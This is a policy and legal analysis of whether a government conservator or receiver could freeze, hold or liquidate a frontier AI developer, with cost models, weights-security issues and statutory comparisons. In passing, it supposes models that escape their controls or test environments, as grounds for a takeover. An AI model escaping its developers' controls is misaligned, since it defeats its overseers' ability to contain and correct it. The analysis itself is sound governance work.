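If a receiver sold an AI developer, the main concern would be the buyer's plans, since a rival might resume the research within days. If the receiver made the buyer promise not to train more capable models, the price would probably fall, and creditors could argue that the receiver had neglected its duty.

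### Preserving and liquidating at the same time

The usual distinction, that a conservator preserves and a receiver liquidates, describes what happens to the company better than what happens to its business. At IndyMac, the FDIC liquidated the company as receiver while preserving its business as conservator. At Silicon Valley Bank, it achieved much the same result through a receivership and a bridge institution. IndyMac's conservator was preparing a sale from the first day, as a receiver would.

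The choice between a conservator and a receiver still matters to owners and creditors, whose rights a receivership reduces to claims for money. It also affects how long the business can wait, because a bridge institution can last at most five years, while neither statute sets a time limit for a conservatorship. If no buyer appears before the bridge institution's time runs out, the FDIC has to dissolve it, and the business may end too.

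None of these custodians preserved a business by stopping it.

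## What would freezing frontier AI work require of a custodian?

A custodian told to freeze an AI developer would have to decide which computing jobs to stop, who may still use the models, where to keep the weights and which bills to keep paying. Those decisions depend on how much of the work the government wants to stop. A custodian who takes over a bank, by contrast, can begin by opening the branches on the next business day.

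### Three degrees of freeze

| Degree | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Research freeze | Training new frontier models, and research aimed at more capable ones | Customer service, and the staff's use of existing models |
| Internal-use freeze | The same, plus the staff's own use of the strongest models | Customer service |
| Full shutdown | All use of the models | Guarding the weights, hardware and records |

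A research freeze would place one company under roughly the limits that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes for the world. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow existing AI to stay in use.

A custodian could copy the limit on training, which is fairly easy to check, but that would not be enough. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out, better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a tight cap on computing. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match this year's model next year with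 a third of the computing. The custodian would therefore have to stop research on algorithms too, and some of that research needs only small experiments.

Updates to existing models are harder to classify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training, post-training and inference (running a finished model to get answers) as activities a government might need to restrict separately. Post-training adjusts a model after its main training run, and developers use it both to add skills and to correct faults. A custodian who banned post-training could not repair a model that customers were using, but one who allowed it would have to judge which updates were repairs.

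Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready the tools for a halt are. They see no technical obstacle to monitoring data centers or keeping track of key researchers. They expect that it would take significant effort to define and ban dangerous lines of algorithmic research and to watch researchers to enforce the ban. These ratings apply to governments policing many developers from outside. A custodian would have an easier job, because it would control the company's computing accounts, payroll and door passes.

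### When the models do the research

Sending the researchers home might not stop the research, because AI models now do part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase.

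In September the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main figures appear in a Chinese news report by 吕 (2026), *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. In August Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that a person set a broad goal and Claude did most of the work, while people supervised and made the final decisions. About 30,000 AI agents were running on the company's internal platform at any time. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

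Somebody still has to set the goals, but a few employees with access to the strongest model could continue a research program while supposedly doing maintenance. This risk is the main argument for an internal-use freeze.

The custodian would first have to decide which models were strong enough to ban, and the evidence may be inconclusive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessors had extensive access, yet much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain.

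An internal-use freeze would also make the company harder to run. If a data pipeline fails overnight, an Anthropic engineer can give Claude the error report and have it read the logs, find the cause, write and test a repair, and restart the job. Without Claude, engineers would have to do this themselves, in a codebase that Claude largely wrote.

The ban also would not reach customers, who could use the same models for their own AI research. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more harmful one, and he proposes monitoring inference on such models for prohibited work. A custodian could also limit what it sold. Similarly, OpenAI said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first reserve the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of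 IPOs* (2026).

A full shutdown is technically the simplest of the three. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that exist only in data centers, and an inspector can easily see whether a data center has power. But a shutdown would cut off every customer and end safety research on the models.

### The cryptography pause

In late 2026 the US government obtained a much narrower halt without appointing a custodian. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the government, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for US intelligence, then asked AI companies to pause this kind of research.

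Accounts differ slightly on whether all the companies complied. On December 6, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that this was unclear. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. They said Anthropic had held off since October and Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November.

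The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on December 5 does not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman was more accommodating in a podcast released the next day, saying the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

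The episode shows that a request can be enough when companies are willing to cooperate. It required very little of the government, and the companies kept their owners, managers and customers. The weakness of a request is that compliance is hard to verify. The public learned of the pause from anonymous sources, and Geo News reported that it was unclear how the government would impose the stricter rules the NSA was considering, or which agency would police them. Those rules could include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and giving the NSA a first look at any important finding. A custodian with access to the computing records would know whether the work had stopped.

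Even a narrow halt had to cover the models as well as the researchers, because a model that is good at mathematics in general may also be good at breaking codes. A freeze that banned only certain subjects would have the same problem, so the custodian would have to monitor what people asked the models to do.

The pause also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, who noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Researchers were frustrated, and some foreign cryptographers risked having the government classify their work and bar them from seeing it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

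Soghoian's objection is weaker against a pause of a few weeks than against a long freeze. A short pause may give defenders time to replace weak cryptography. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A custodian at one company could contain a danger specific to that company, such as a model that had escaped its controls, but would do little to slow the field.

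### What happens to idle assets

Model weights go out of date but do not wear out. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The harder task is to make sure that nobody else has the weights. A custodian would need to find every copy, and training creates many because developers run a model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs, the custodian could not account for weights that someone had extracted from the hardware. Barnett thinks extraction would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Someone might also have moved a copy elsewhere before the custodian arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and a custodian who kept one set would have the same difficulty ruling out others.

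A thief could run a stolen model on a cluster of just a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 or 100,000. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. But it warned that current security might not stop sophisticated attackers, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. In the policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aimed to protect weights from criminals, insiders and less targeted state hacking, and expected to need a higher standard against determined state attackers.

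A full shutdown would make model weights easier to secure, because a custodian could keep unused weights offline in two or three vaults. Weights that serve customers have to be on working machines with some connection to the outside world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a small number of physical locations, though it cautions that security against the most capable states could still take many years.

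Chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, because newer ones do more work for the same money. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. If they lost a quarter of their value each year, the first year in storage would cost almost $800 million and produce nothing.

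Developers that rent their chips avoid this loss but have to keep paying the rent. If a custodian repudiated the leases, the supplier would look for another tenant, and the most likely one might be a rival laboratory. Giving up the chips could therefore speed up the research the government was worried about.

Staff are the asset a custodian is most likely to lose. It can offer people money to stay but cannot force them to, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Researchers who joined a laboratory to build new models may not want to stay once that work is frozen. Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, which makes them easier to track but also means that a few departures could matter a great deal. He worries that some might move to countries where they could not be monitored.

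Some of their knowledge remains in code, experiment logs and internal messages, which the custodian would have to guard as carefully as the weights. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

In a research freeze, customers would lose nothing at first but would gradually leave as rivals released better models. A full shutdown would force them to find another supplier the same day. Many would not return, so the company could lose most of its business even if it reopened with the same weights.

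### How long the money lasts

Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion in June 2026, according to Fortune, but much of that value presumably depended on models it had not yet built. A freeze would delay those models indefinitely, and the company would still have to pay its bills.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion in cash. Each month it earns $3 billion from its services and owes $4 billion for computing and $500 million for staff and everything else. These round figures are invented, but the computing bill is in proportion to Anthropic's recent computing agreements, which would come to about $4.3 billion a month if the estimated maximum of $517 billion were paid evenly over ten years.

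This company normally loses $1.5 billion a month, which investors cover. Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September 2026. A frozen company would find it much harder to raise money, so the example assumes that it raises none.

| | What happens to monthly revenue | Loss in the first month | How long the cash lasts |
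|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | Stays at $3 billion | $1.5 billion | 20 months |
| Research freeze | Falls by $100 million each month, as rivals' models improve | $1.5 billion | About 14 months |
| Internal-use freeze | Falls by $200 million each month, as repairs also slow down | $1.5 billion | Nearly 12 months |
| Full shutdown | Stops at once | $4.5 billion | Nearly 7 months |

In the research freeze, the loss is $1.5 billion in the first month and grows by $100 million each month, so total losses reach $30 billion at about the end of month 14. In the internal-use freeze, the monthly loss starts at the same amount but grows by $200 million each month. The rates at which customers leave are guesses, but the result for a full shutdown does not depend on them.

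How long the shut-down company's cash lasts depends far more on the computing bill than on the payroll. The cash would last 12 months if the custodian canceled half of the computing contracts, and five years if it canceled all of them, ignoring any compensation for the suppliers. The cheapest way to preserve the weights and the staff is therefore to give up the hardware, which a freeze is also supposed to preserve. Keeping everything for two years would cost $108 billion, of which the company could pay $30 billion. The other $78 billion, about two-fifths of what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together had drawn from the Treasury by mid-2012, would most likely come from taxpayers.

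A research freeze would be much cheaper, and the custodian might reduce the cost further by using the idle training chips to serve more customers. But the custodian would then have a financial reason to expand the service and to improve the models just enough to keep customers.

### What counts as running a model

An order to preserve a model without running it would stop two activities that a government might want to continue, serving customers and safety research. Every answer to a customer requires running the model. Safety researchers run it to give it tasks, observe what happens inside it as it works, and check whether a change has removed a fault. Testing such a change usually means altering the weights, which is a small amount of training.

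吕 reports that Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its research and development computing to safety research during a sample week in July, or about 12 percent counting only research that AI carried out. If research took half of the invented company's $4 billion monthly computing bill, safety work at the 6 percent rate would cost $120 million a month. A custodian who kept that much computing and all the staff, but canceled everything else, could continue for about four years.

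The 12 percent figure points to a difficulty, though. AI does some of the safety research, so freezing internal use would slow the work that might show when the freeze could safely end. An exception for safety research would give staff a reason to keep using the strongest models, and the research might also help someone build a better model. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a research assistant.

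A custodian can do some preservation work without running a model. For example, a custodian can confirm that a stored file is intact by calculating its checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. But an investigator trying to find out why a model misbehaved will probably need to reproduce the behavior, and an engineer checking whether a shut-down service can restart will need to start it.

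Running a model covers five acts that a custodian may need to treat differently: loading the weights onto chips, producing answers, changing the weights, using the answers in research, and giving outsiders access. A research freeze allows the model to produce answers but restricts changes to the weights and the use of answers in capability research. A full shutdown forbids all five acts.

Barnett describes how a monitor can check chip use either by looking for forbidden kinds of work or by verifying that the chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models is simpler for a custodian who controls the data centers, since it does not require reading users' requests. But people can still use an approved model for forbidden research, so a custodian who wanted to allow safety work and prevent capability work would have to look at the requests as well.

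## Would either mandate permit a freeze?

Neither mandate would permit a complete, lasting freeze. A conservator could keep the assets and leave the owners' shares in place, but would struggle to justify stopping the business. A receiver could stop the business on the first day, but would then have to sell it.

Suppose Congress copied the Recovery Act word for word, with "AI developer" in place of "regulated entity" and a new AI agency in place of FHFA. The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that FHFA's powers "substantially parallel" the FDIC's, so copying the bank statute instead would give mostly the same results. Courts have applied the two laws only to banks, savings institutions and mortgage companies, so any conclusion about an AI developer is an inference from those rulings and the wording of the statutes.

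### Could the agency take over a solvent developer?

Most of the Recovery Act's twelve grounds for appointment concern money, and the others concern lawbreaking, concealment, defiance of orders and consent. A developer with plenty of cash, honest records and a dangerous research program might meet none of the twelve.

The closest legal ground is "an unsafe or unsound condition to transact business". Read literally, this could describe a laboratory whose models keep escaping from their test environments. It also doesn't mention financial loss, whereas the ground on unsafe practices applies only if they are likely to cause insolvency, waste assets or weaken the firm. But judges usually read a vague phrase in light of the words around it, and most of the surrounding grounds are about capital, debts and losses. The courts upheld the takeover of Franklin Savings even though its owners said the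 firm met every capital requirement, but the danger in that case was to Franklin's own finances.

The agency could argue that dangerous research threatens a developer's finances too, because an accident could bring ruinous lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt several AI start-ups. It treated Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, as a possible exception, and by June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion. But a developer that large could endanger many people and remain solvent. And if the agency waited until an accident made a developer insolvent, it would take over too late to prevent the harm.

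Willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order is a more promising ground for a takeover. FHFA issues such orders as the companies' ordinary regulator, and the Supreme Court listed its other supervisory powers in *Collins*. FHFA must approve the companies' new products, can order them to acquire or dispose of any asset, and can impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. If Congress copied these powers as well as the custodian's mandate, the AI agency could order a developer to stop a training run and take over the developer only if it refused.

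The threat of a takeover would make such an order much stronger, because a penalty of $2 million a day comes to about $60 million a month, just over 1 percent of what the hypothetical developer in the earlier cash example spends. But this route could be slow, because the order has to become final first, and the developer might keep working while it contested the order.

The government can act much faster without a custodian, as it did in June 2026. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls almost 20 days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and work with the government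 on future releases. The government did not have to show that Anthropic was insolvent or had broken any law on safe practices. But its order restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop research.

Even with a valid ground, the agency would need a permitted purpose. Under the Recovery Act, an appointment must be for "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up the affairs" of the firm. Freezing its research is not on that list, though reorganizing comes closest. In *Perry Capital*, the D.C. Circuit read "reorganizing" broadly enough to cover a new dividend formula, but a halt to research would stretch the word much further. The developer would have 30 days to ask a court to remove the agency, and the court would have to decide the case on its merits.

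### What a conservator could stop

If the agency got past these obstacles, a conservator would have clear advantages. It may "preserve and conserve" the company's property, and nothing requires it to sell. The shares survive, so the agency could return the company if the danger turned out to be smaller than it feared. The Recovery Act also sets no test for ending a conservatorship. It mentions the director ending one only in a clause on when the agency may destroy old records. The agency could therefore wait as long as it thought necessary, provided the company stayed solvent.

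Either kind of custodian would have some tools for tracing stray copies of the weights. Under the U.S. Code, it could issue subpoenas and ask a court to place a person's assets under court control and appoint a trustee to hold them. It would not have to prove immediate and irreparable harm, as applicants for such an order normally must. It could also undo fraudulent transfers from the previous five years, but only of property in which an insider or debtor had an interest, so this power may not cover weights that belonged to the company. These powers are better suited to hidden money than to files, because someone who hands over one copy of a file may keep another.

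The main objection to using a conservator for a freeze is that a conservator must "carry on the business". In *Collins*, the Supreme Court wrote that a conservator's actions must also be necessary to make the company sound and solvent. Stopping research at a solvent developer would fail that test because it would weaken the developer's finances. The agency also could not argue that the company was still operating, an argument that helped FHFA win in *Collins*. If a freeze exceeded the conservator's powers, a court could stop it, because the ban on court interference covers only authorized actions.

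The agency's best answer would be that the developer's business is selling access to its models, not research. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) examines what could justify the companies' high valuations, and its baseline is the sale of access through subscriptions, business accounts and paid usage by other companies' software. If selling access is the business, then research is an investment in future products, and a conservator who paused it would still be carrying on the business. Conservators have made comparable cuts before. The RTC limited growth at failed savings institutions, and FHFA shrank the mortgage portfolios that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held for themselves.

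This answer gets weaker with time. If models lose their value within months, as Schneier and Sanders argue, a developer that cannot replace them will have less business to carry on each quarter. The answer also does not cover a full shutdown, which would leave no business to carry on.

The agency could also point out that the power to preserve assets appears twice in the Recovery Act, once joined to the instruction to carry on the business and once on its own in a list of powers that conservators and receivers share. The same list lets either one perform the firm's functions that are "consistent with the appointment", which implies that some functions might not be. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "may" as permission helps the agency, but a lower court would probably give more weight to the Supreme Court's later description of a conservator's job. A research freeze under a conservator is therefore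 doubtful, and a full shutdown is probably unlawful.

### Whom the conservator would serve

A conservator that could stop the research might prefer to continue it for the government's benefit. The "or the Agency" clause, as the Supreme Court reads it, would let the conservator put the public's interests ahead of the company's. Officials who had just gained control of a frontier laboratory could easily persuade themselves that the public would benefit from its next model.

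Signs of that temptation have already appeared. In June 2026, President Trump said that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By November the federal government owned stakes in 40 companies in various industries. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes these holdings as bids for control with no exit strategy.

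Military agencies might also want the models. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory who writes as jhallard, describes a fictional scenario in which the Department of War increases its demands on Anthropic. The department first wants an existing model on its own terms, then the latest one, and finally a version retrained to stop refusing certain military and surveillance tasks. The scenario extends a real dispute from February 2026, when the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service.

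The Recovery Act offers some protection against this by barring other agencies from directing the custodian, so the Department of War could not order the AI agency to hand over a model. But since *Collins*, the President can fire a single director who refuses to cooperate.

The clause on the agency's interests could also support a freeze. If the public would be safer without the next model, the agency could stop work on it even though the company would suffer. However, the clause covers only actions the Act already authorizes, and the action the Supreme Court approved in *Collins* was still a form of rehabilitation. The agency would also judge the public interest itself, so the clause would support a freeze only as long as the agency wanted one.

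### How a freeze leads to receivership

A conservator who froze a developer could lose the job because of the freeze. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The conservator stops the research, and the developer's revenue falls as customers move to rivals with better models.
2. Investors who used to cover the losses stop doing so.
3. The cash runs out and the developer stops paying most of its bills.
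4. After 60 days of this, the Recovery Act requires the director to appoint a receiver, once the director has made a written finding.
5. The conservatorship ends immediately, and the receiver has to liquidate the company.

The invented developer starts with $30 billion in cash and loses between $1.5 billion and $4.5 billion in the first month, depending on the degree of freeze. If nobody lends or gives it more, and it cancels no contracts, the timetable is:

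| Degree of freeze | Cash runs out after | Receivership becomes compulsory after |
|---|---|---|
| Research freeze | About 14 months | About 16 months |
| Internal-use freeze | Nearly 12 months | Nearly 14 months |
| Full shutdown | Nearly 7 months | Nearly 9 months |

It could happen sooner, because the 60-day rule also applies to a company that owes more than it owns. Suppose the developer has five years left on its computing contracts at $4 billion a month, or $240 billion. The right to use the chips may be worth about what the developer pays while it is using them, but once they are idle, that right is worth only what another tenant would pay. If that were 80 percent of the price, the developer would owe $48 billion more than the contracts were worth, which exceeds all its cash.

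The Act does not make clear whether future payments of this kind count as obligations. If they do, the developer's solvency would depend on the value of its other assets, mainly its model weights. A high valuation is hard to justify for weights that nobody may use or sell. The director might then have to find the developer insolvent while it still had months of cash.

Repudiating the computing contracts would slow the process, but it would also give up the hardware that the freeze was meant to keep. A conservator can use rented chips while it decides whether to keep them, because accepting a supplier's services does not remove the right to repudiate the contract later. It must pay the contract price for the services it accepts, but after repudiation it would not owe the supplier's lost profits.

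A reluctant director might also be able to avoid the 60-day rule. The Act requires regular solvency checks only for "critically undercapitalized" firms, a term it defines by capital standards written for housing finance companies. AI developers have no such standards. Unless Congress wrote some, the director of an AI agency could avoid a compulsory receivership by never making the written finding. The conservator would still have to pay suppliers what it owed under their contracts, even during the 45-day bar on canceling them.

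Congress could avoid the problem by copying the bank statute instead. The U.S. Code section *Insurance Funds*, which governs bank takeovers, has no 60-day rule. Under a similar law, a regulator could leave an insolvent developer in conservatorship with no legal deadline, though someone would still have to pay the developer's bills.

A long freeze under a conservator therefore needs outside money. The fully shut-down developer would need $54 billion a year to keep everything once its cash was gone. In his scenario, jhallard expects the government to guarantee a struggling laboratory's loans and computing contracts, because its failure would hurt the large technology companies that supply and invest in it. The Open Markets Institute urges policymakers to resist that kind of rescue. Congress might be more willing to pay for a freeze than for a bailout, but much of the money would go to the same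 suppliers.

### What a receiver could stop, and what it would have to sell

A receiver would be much better than a conservator at stopping work. It has no duty to carry on the business, so it could end training, internal use and customer service on the day of its appointment. The Eighth Circuit held in the Minnesota leases case that a receiver has its own right to repudiate contracts, even those an earlier conservator kept. Owners would have only a claim for payment, so they could not insist that the business restart.

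The receiver could also pay to keep the assets safe. Its expenses come ahead of all other unsecured claims, and under the Recovery Act they include the "actual, necessary costs" of preserving the failed firm's property. The receiver would therefore pay for guards and a vault before it paid ordinary creditors. A receiver also has stronger protection than a conservator against creditors and suppliers.

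But the receiver "shall" liquidate the company and must seek the best price for its assets. The highest bidder would probably be someone who could use them, most likely another frontier developer. A receivership meant to stop dangerous research could therefore help a rival continue it.

The weights are the clearest danger. *The New Distressed Asset*, from the law firm Spencer Fane, says a failed AI company's most valuable assets are often its training data and model weights, which it calls "intangible, illiquid, and legally radioactive". Such assets attract few buyers, which makes a sale to a rival more likely. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, says the law commonly protects weights as trade secrets, if it protects them at all. Bidders would want to test the model before paying, so the receiver would have to run it for them and keep them from copying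 it.

The chips could also end up with a rival, once the receiver stopped renting them.

According to jhallard, a handful of researchers can determine whether a company leads the field or falls behind, and they move easily between companies. But he points out that Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not regained a place among the top US laboratories. If he is right, a rival that hired part of a frozen developer's staff would gain less than their reputations suggest, because much of a team's value comes from how its members work together. Liquidation would destroy that value, and a later government could not rebuild it by hiring the same people.

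But staff could also leave under a conservator. In jhallard's scenario, the first senior researchers resign soon after the government compels a single change to a model, long before it takes control of the company. The risk to weights and chips is therefore a stronger objection to a receiver than the risk of losing staff.

A receiver that wanted to prevent this could use its freedom over how and when to sell. The Recovery Act lets it realize upon the assets "in such manner as the Agency deems appropriate" and sets no deadline for finishing the receivership of the original company. The receiver could sell the office furniture in the first year and keep the weights for several more. The government could also buy the weights itself if it made the best offer. The bank statute would make delay even easier, because it says a receiver "may" liquidate.

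Creditors would object that a receiver with no intention of selling is not liquidating. They would have a good argument under the word "shall", but they might have trouble getting a court to hear it. The Act bars most lawsuits over assets in a receivership, and in the Franklin case the Tenth Circuit refused to examine whether the RTC had a hidden motive. A delay of a few years might therefore survive. A permanent hold would contradict the receiver's basic instruction, and the cost of storage would come out of the creditors' share.

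Receivership is also hard to reverse. The developer could sue within 30 days to remove the receiver, but the ban on court interference would probably prevent a judge from blocking sales in the meantime. If the developer won, it might have no assets left. Even if a court canceled a sale of model weights, it could not be sure that the buyer had kept no copy.

### A receiver for the old company and a conservator for the new

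The agency could try to combine the two mandates, as the FDIC did at IndyMac. It would become receiver of the old developer and conservator of a new company that only served existing customers. The new company would take over the customer contracts, the released models, and the engineers and chips needed to maintain the service. The research program would stay with the old company, and the receiver would close the program.

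This division fits the wording of the two mandates. The conservator would have a business to carry on and would not be stopping any research, because the new company would never have done any. The receiver would have no duty to continue the old company's research. In a footnote to *Collins*, the Supreme Court called the two roles "very different", but the RTC and the FDIC have often held both at once, for different companies.

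The new company might also cover its own costs for a while. Suppose that serving customers takes half of the invented developer's computing, at $2 billion a month, and that the service staff cost another $300 million. With $3 billion in monthly revenue, it would start with a surplus of $700 million a month. If revenue then fell by $100 million each month, the surplus would be gone in the eighth month. The company could delay this by giving up chips as customers left.

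The plan's weakness is that the receiver, who has to sell, would hold the most dangerous assets. These include the unreleased models, training code and experiment records, which are also what a rival would most want to buy.

The agency could reduce this risk by also transferring the research assets to the new company, whose charter would limit its business to serving existing customers. The conservator could then carry on all of that business while keeping the research assets in storage, with no duty to use or sell them. This is probably the closest the existing wording comes to permitting a research freeze.

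It has three problems, however. First, banking regulators can charter a new bank, but no federal agency charters AI developers. Second, the Recovery Act's version of a successor company would have all the corporate powers of the old one, including the power to do research. Third, the five-year limit would also apply, and anyone who bought the company before then could restart the research.

The second problem is that a conservator's mission is to keep the company sound. The new company would be losing money from the ninth month, so its conservator would want better models to sell. The conservator could begin with small updates and end up running a research program.

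Finally, the owners of the old company would lose everything except a claim for payment, even if the company was solvent at the takeover. A court would probably look closely at a receivership whose main purpose was to separate a healthy company from its research. The owners would presumably also have a stronger claim to compensation than Franklin's owners did.

### The mandates compared, task by task

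In the table below, "permitted" means the text allows the task, "doubtful" means there are good arguments on both sides, and "contrary" means a clause clearly weighs against it. Clause numbers refer to section 4617, the Recovery Act's provision on takeovers. The last column distinguishes the statute's text and court decisions from inference.

| Task | Conservator | Receiver | Deciding clause | Basis |
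|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a solvent developer because its research is dangerous | Doubtful | Doubtful | (a)(3)(C), "unsafe or unsound condition" | Inference |
| Take over a developer that willfully defies a final order | Permitted | Permitted | (a)(3)(D), cease-and-desist orders | Text |
| Stop research but keep serving customers | Doubtful | Permitted during the winding up | (b)(2)(D), "carry on the business"; (b)(2)(E), liquidation | Inference; *Collins* concerned companies that kept operating |
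| Stop all use of the models | Contrary | Permitted | (b)(2)(D); (b)(2)(E) | Inference |
| Cancel computing contracts | Permitted | Permitted | (d)(1), repudiation | Text; courts upheld the matching power in the bank statute |
| Recover copies of the weights from outsiders | Doubtful | Doubtful | (b)(15) and (b)(16), fraudulent transfers and court orders | Inference |
| Keep the weights and never sell them | Permitted while the company is solvent | Contrary | (b)(2)(B), "preserve and conserve"; (b)(2)(E) | Inference |
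| Keep idle chips after the cash runs out | Contrary without outside money | Contrary | (a)(4), the 60-day rule; (b)(2)(E) | Inference |
| Accept a lower price from a safer buyer | Doubtful | Doubtful | (b)(11)(E), highest return and fair treatment of bidders | Inference |
| Run the models for the government | Doubtful | Doubtful | (b)(2)(J), "or the Agency" | Inference from *Collins* |
| Return the company to its owners | Permitted | Contrary | (b)(2)(K), owners' rights end in receivership | Text |

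## What would an order to hold AI assets, without running or selling them, have to say?

The two existing mandates push a custodian either to run the business or to sell it. A hold-only mandate would require the custodian to keep the assets safe and unused. Four existing arrangements come close to this or have a useful special purpose, and anyone drafting a law on AI developers can learn from the problems each has had.

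### Guarding a company until a court decides

When a creditor asks an English court to wind up a company, months can pass before the hearing. If the court thinks the company's property needs protection in the meantime, it can appoint a provisional liquidator, as the Insolvency Service's *Provisional Liquidators* (2011) explains. Section 135 of the Insolvency Act 1986, *Appointment and powers of provisional liquidator* (2013), lets the court set the provisional liquidator's functions and limit their powers in its order.

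The High Court's *Aerovías Del Continente Americano SA Avianca & Ors v Versilia Solutions Limited* (2026) reproduces one such order in full. Versilia ran in-flight sales for airlines and owed several of them about $765,000. On December 10, 2025, a judge appointed two provisional liquidators with fairly standard powers. They could take possession of all the company's property, seize its computers and hard drives, end contracts, and pay or dismiss staff. They could also continue as much of the business as they thought necessary to preserve the assets until the hearing. They could not part with the assets without a further order, except in carrying out these functions. Their pay came from the company's property, and their appointment ended when the court ordered the winding-up two months later.

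This is close to a hold-only mandate, yet the liquidators sold most of the business for £70,000 nine days after their appointment. Customers were canceling their contracts, and a valuer had advised that no better offer would come. The judge, Lance Ashworth, held that the order allowed the sale. In his view, the liquidators had "merely protected and secured the assets by converting them into cash". But he stressed that the facts were unusual and that the liquidators should have asked the court first.

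That makes sense for creditors, who only want the money. Applied to an AI developer, it would let a custodian sell the model weights because they were going out of date. A law would have to require the custodian to protect the weights themselves, not just their value.

Ashworth also called provisional liquidation a "draconian" power because it often destroys the business at once and leaves the owners without redress if the petition fails. The risk is greater when a government minister applies, since a minister does not have to promise to pay damages.

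### Special administration and the Bulb rescue

British law has a separate insolvency procedure for some essential services, called special administration, in which a public goal replaces the usual aims. Under the *Energy Act 2011*, the administrator of a failed energy supplier must keep supplying energy at the lowest practicable cost. The administrator must also make the court's order unnecessary, either by rescuing the company or by transferring its business as a going concern. The administrator may transfer the business only if a rescue would not work or if a transfer would be better for creditors or shareholders.

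The High Court first used the procedure for an energy supplier in November 2021, when Bulb, which had 1.5 million customers, failed. It appointed three administrators from the advisory firm Teneo, who kept the service running normally. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), the government agreed to provide up to £1.7 billion. The law firm Walker Morris (2022) noted that the court approved repayment terms outside the usual order of priority.

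The money came with conditions. Before the administrators took office, ministers had decided that Bulb should buy its energy a day ahead instead of fixing prices in advance. Ofgem, the energy regulator, advised fixing at least some of them. The government took that risk and saved an estimated £240.7 million, but the case shows how much control a custodian can lose to its funder.

The administrators' advisers approached 77 potential buyers and investors but received only one final bid, from Octopus Energy. The customers moved to Octopus in December 2022, after 13 months. The National Audit Office counted £52.7 million in fees charged by the administrators and their advisers up to the end of January 2023, most of it from before the move. It put the total public outlay at £3.02 billion before repayments.

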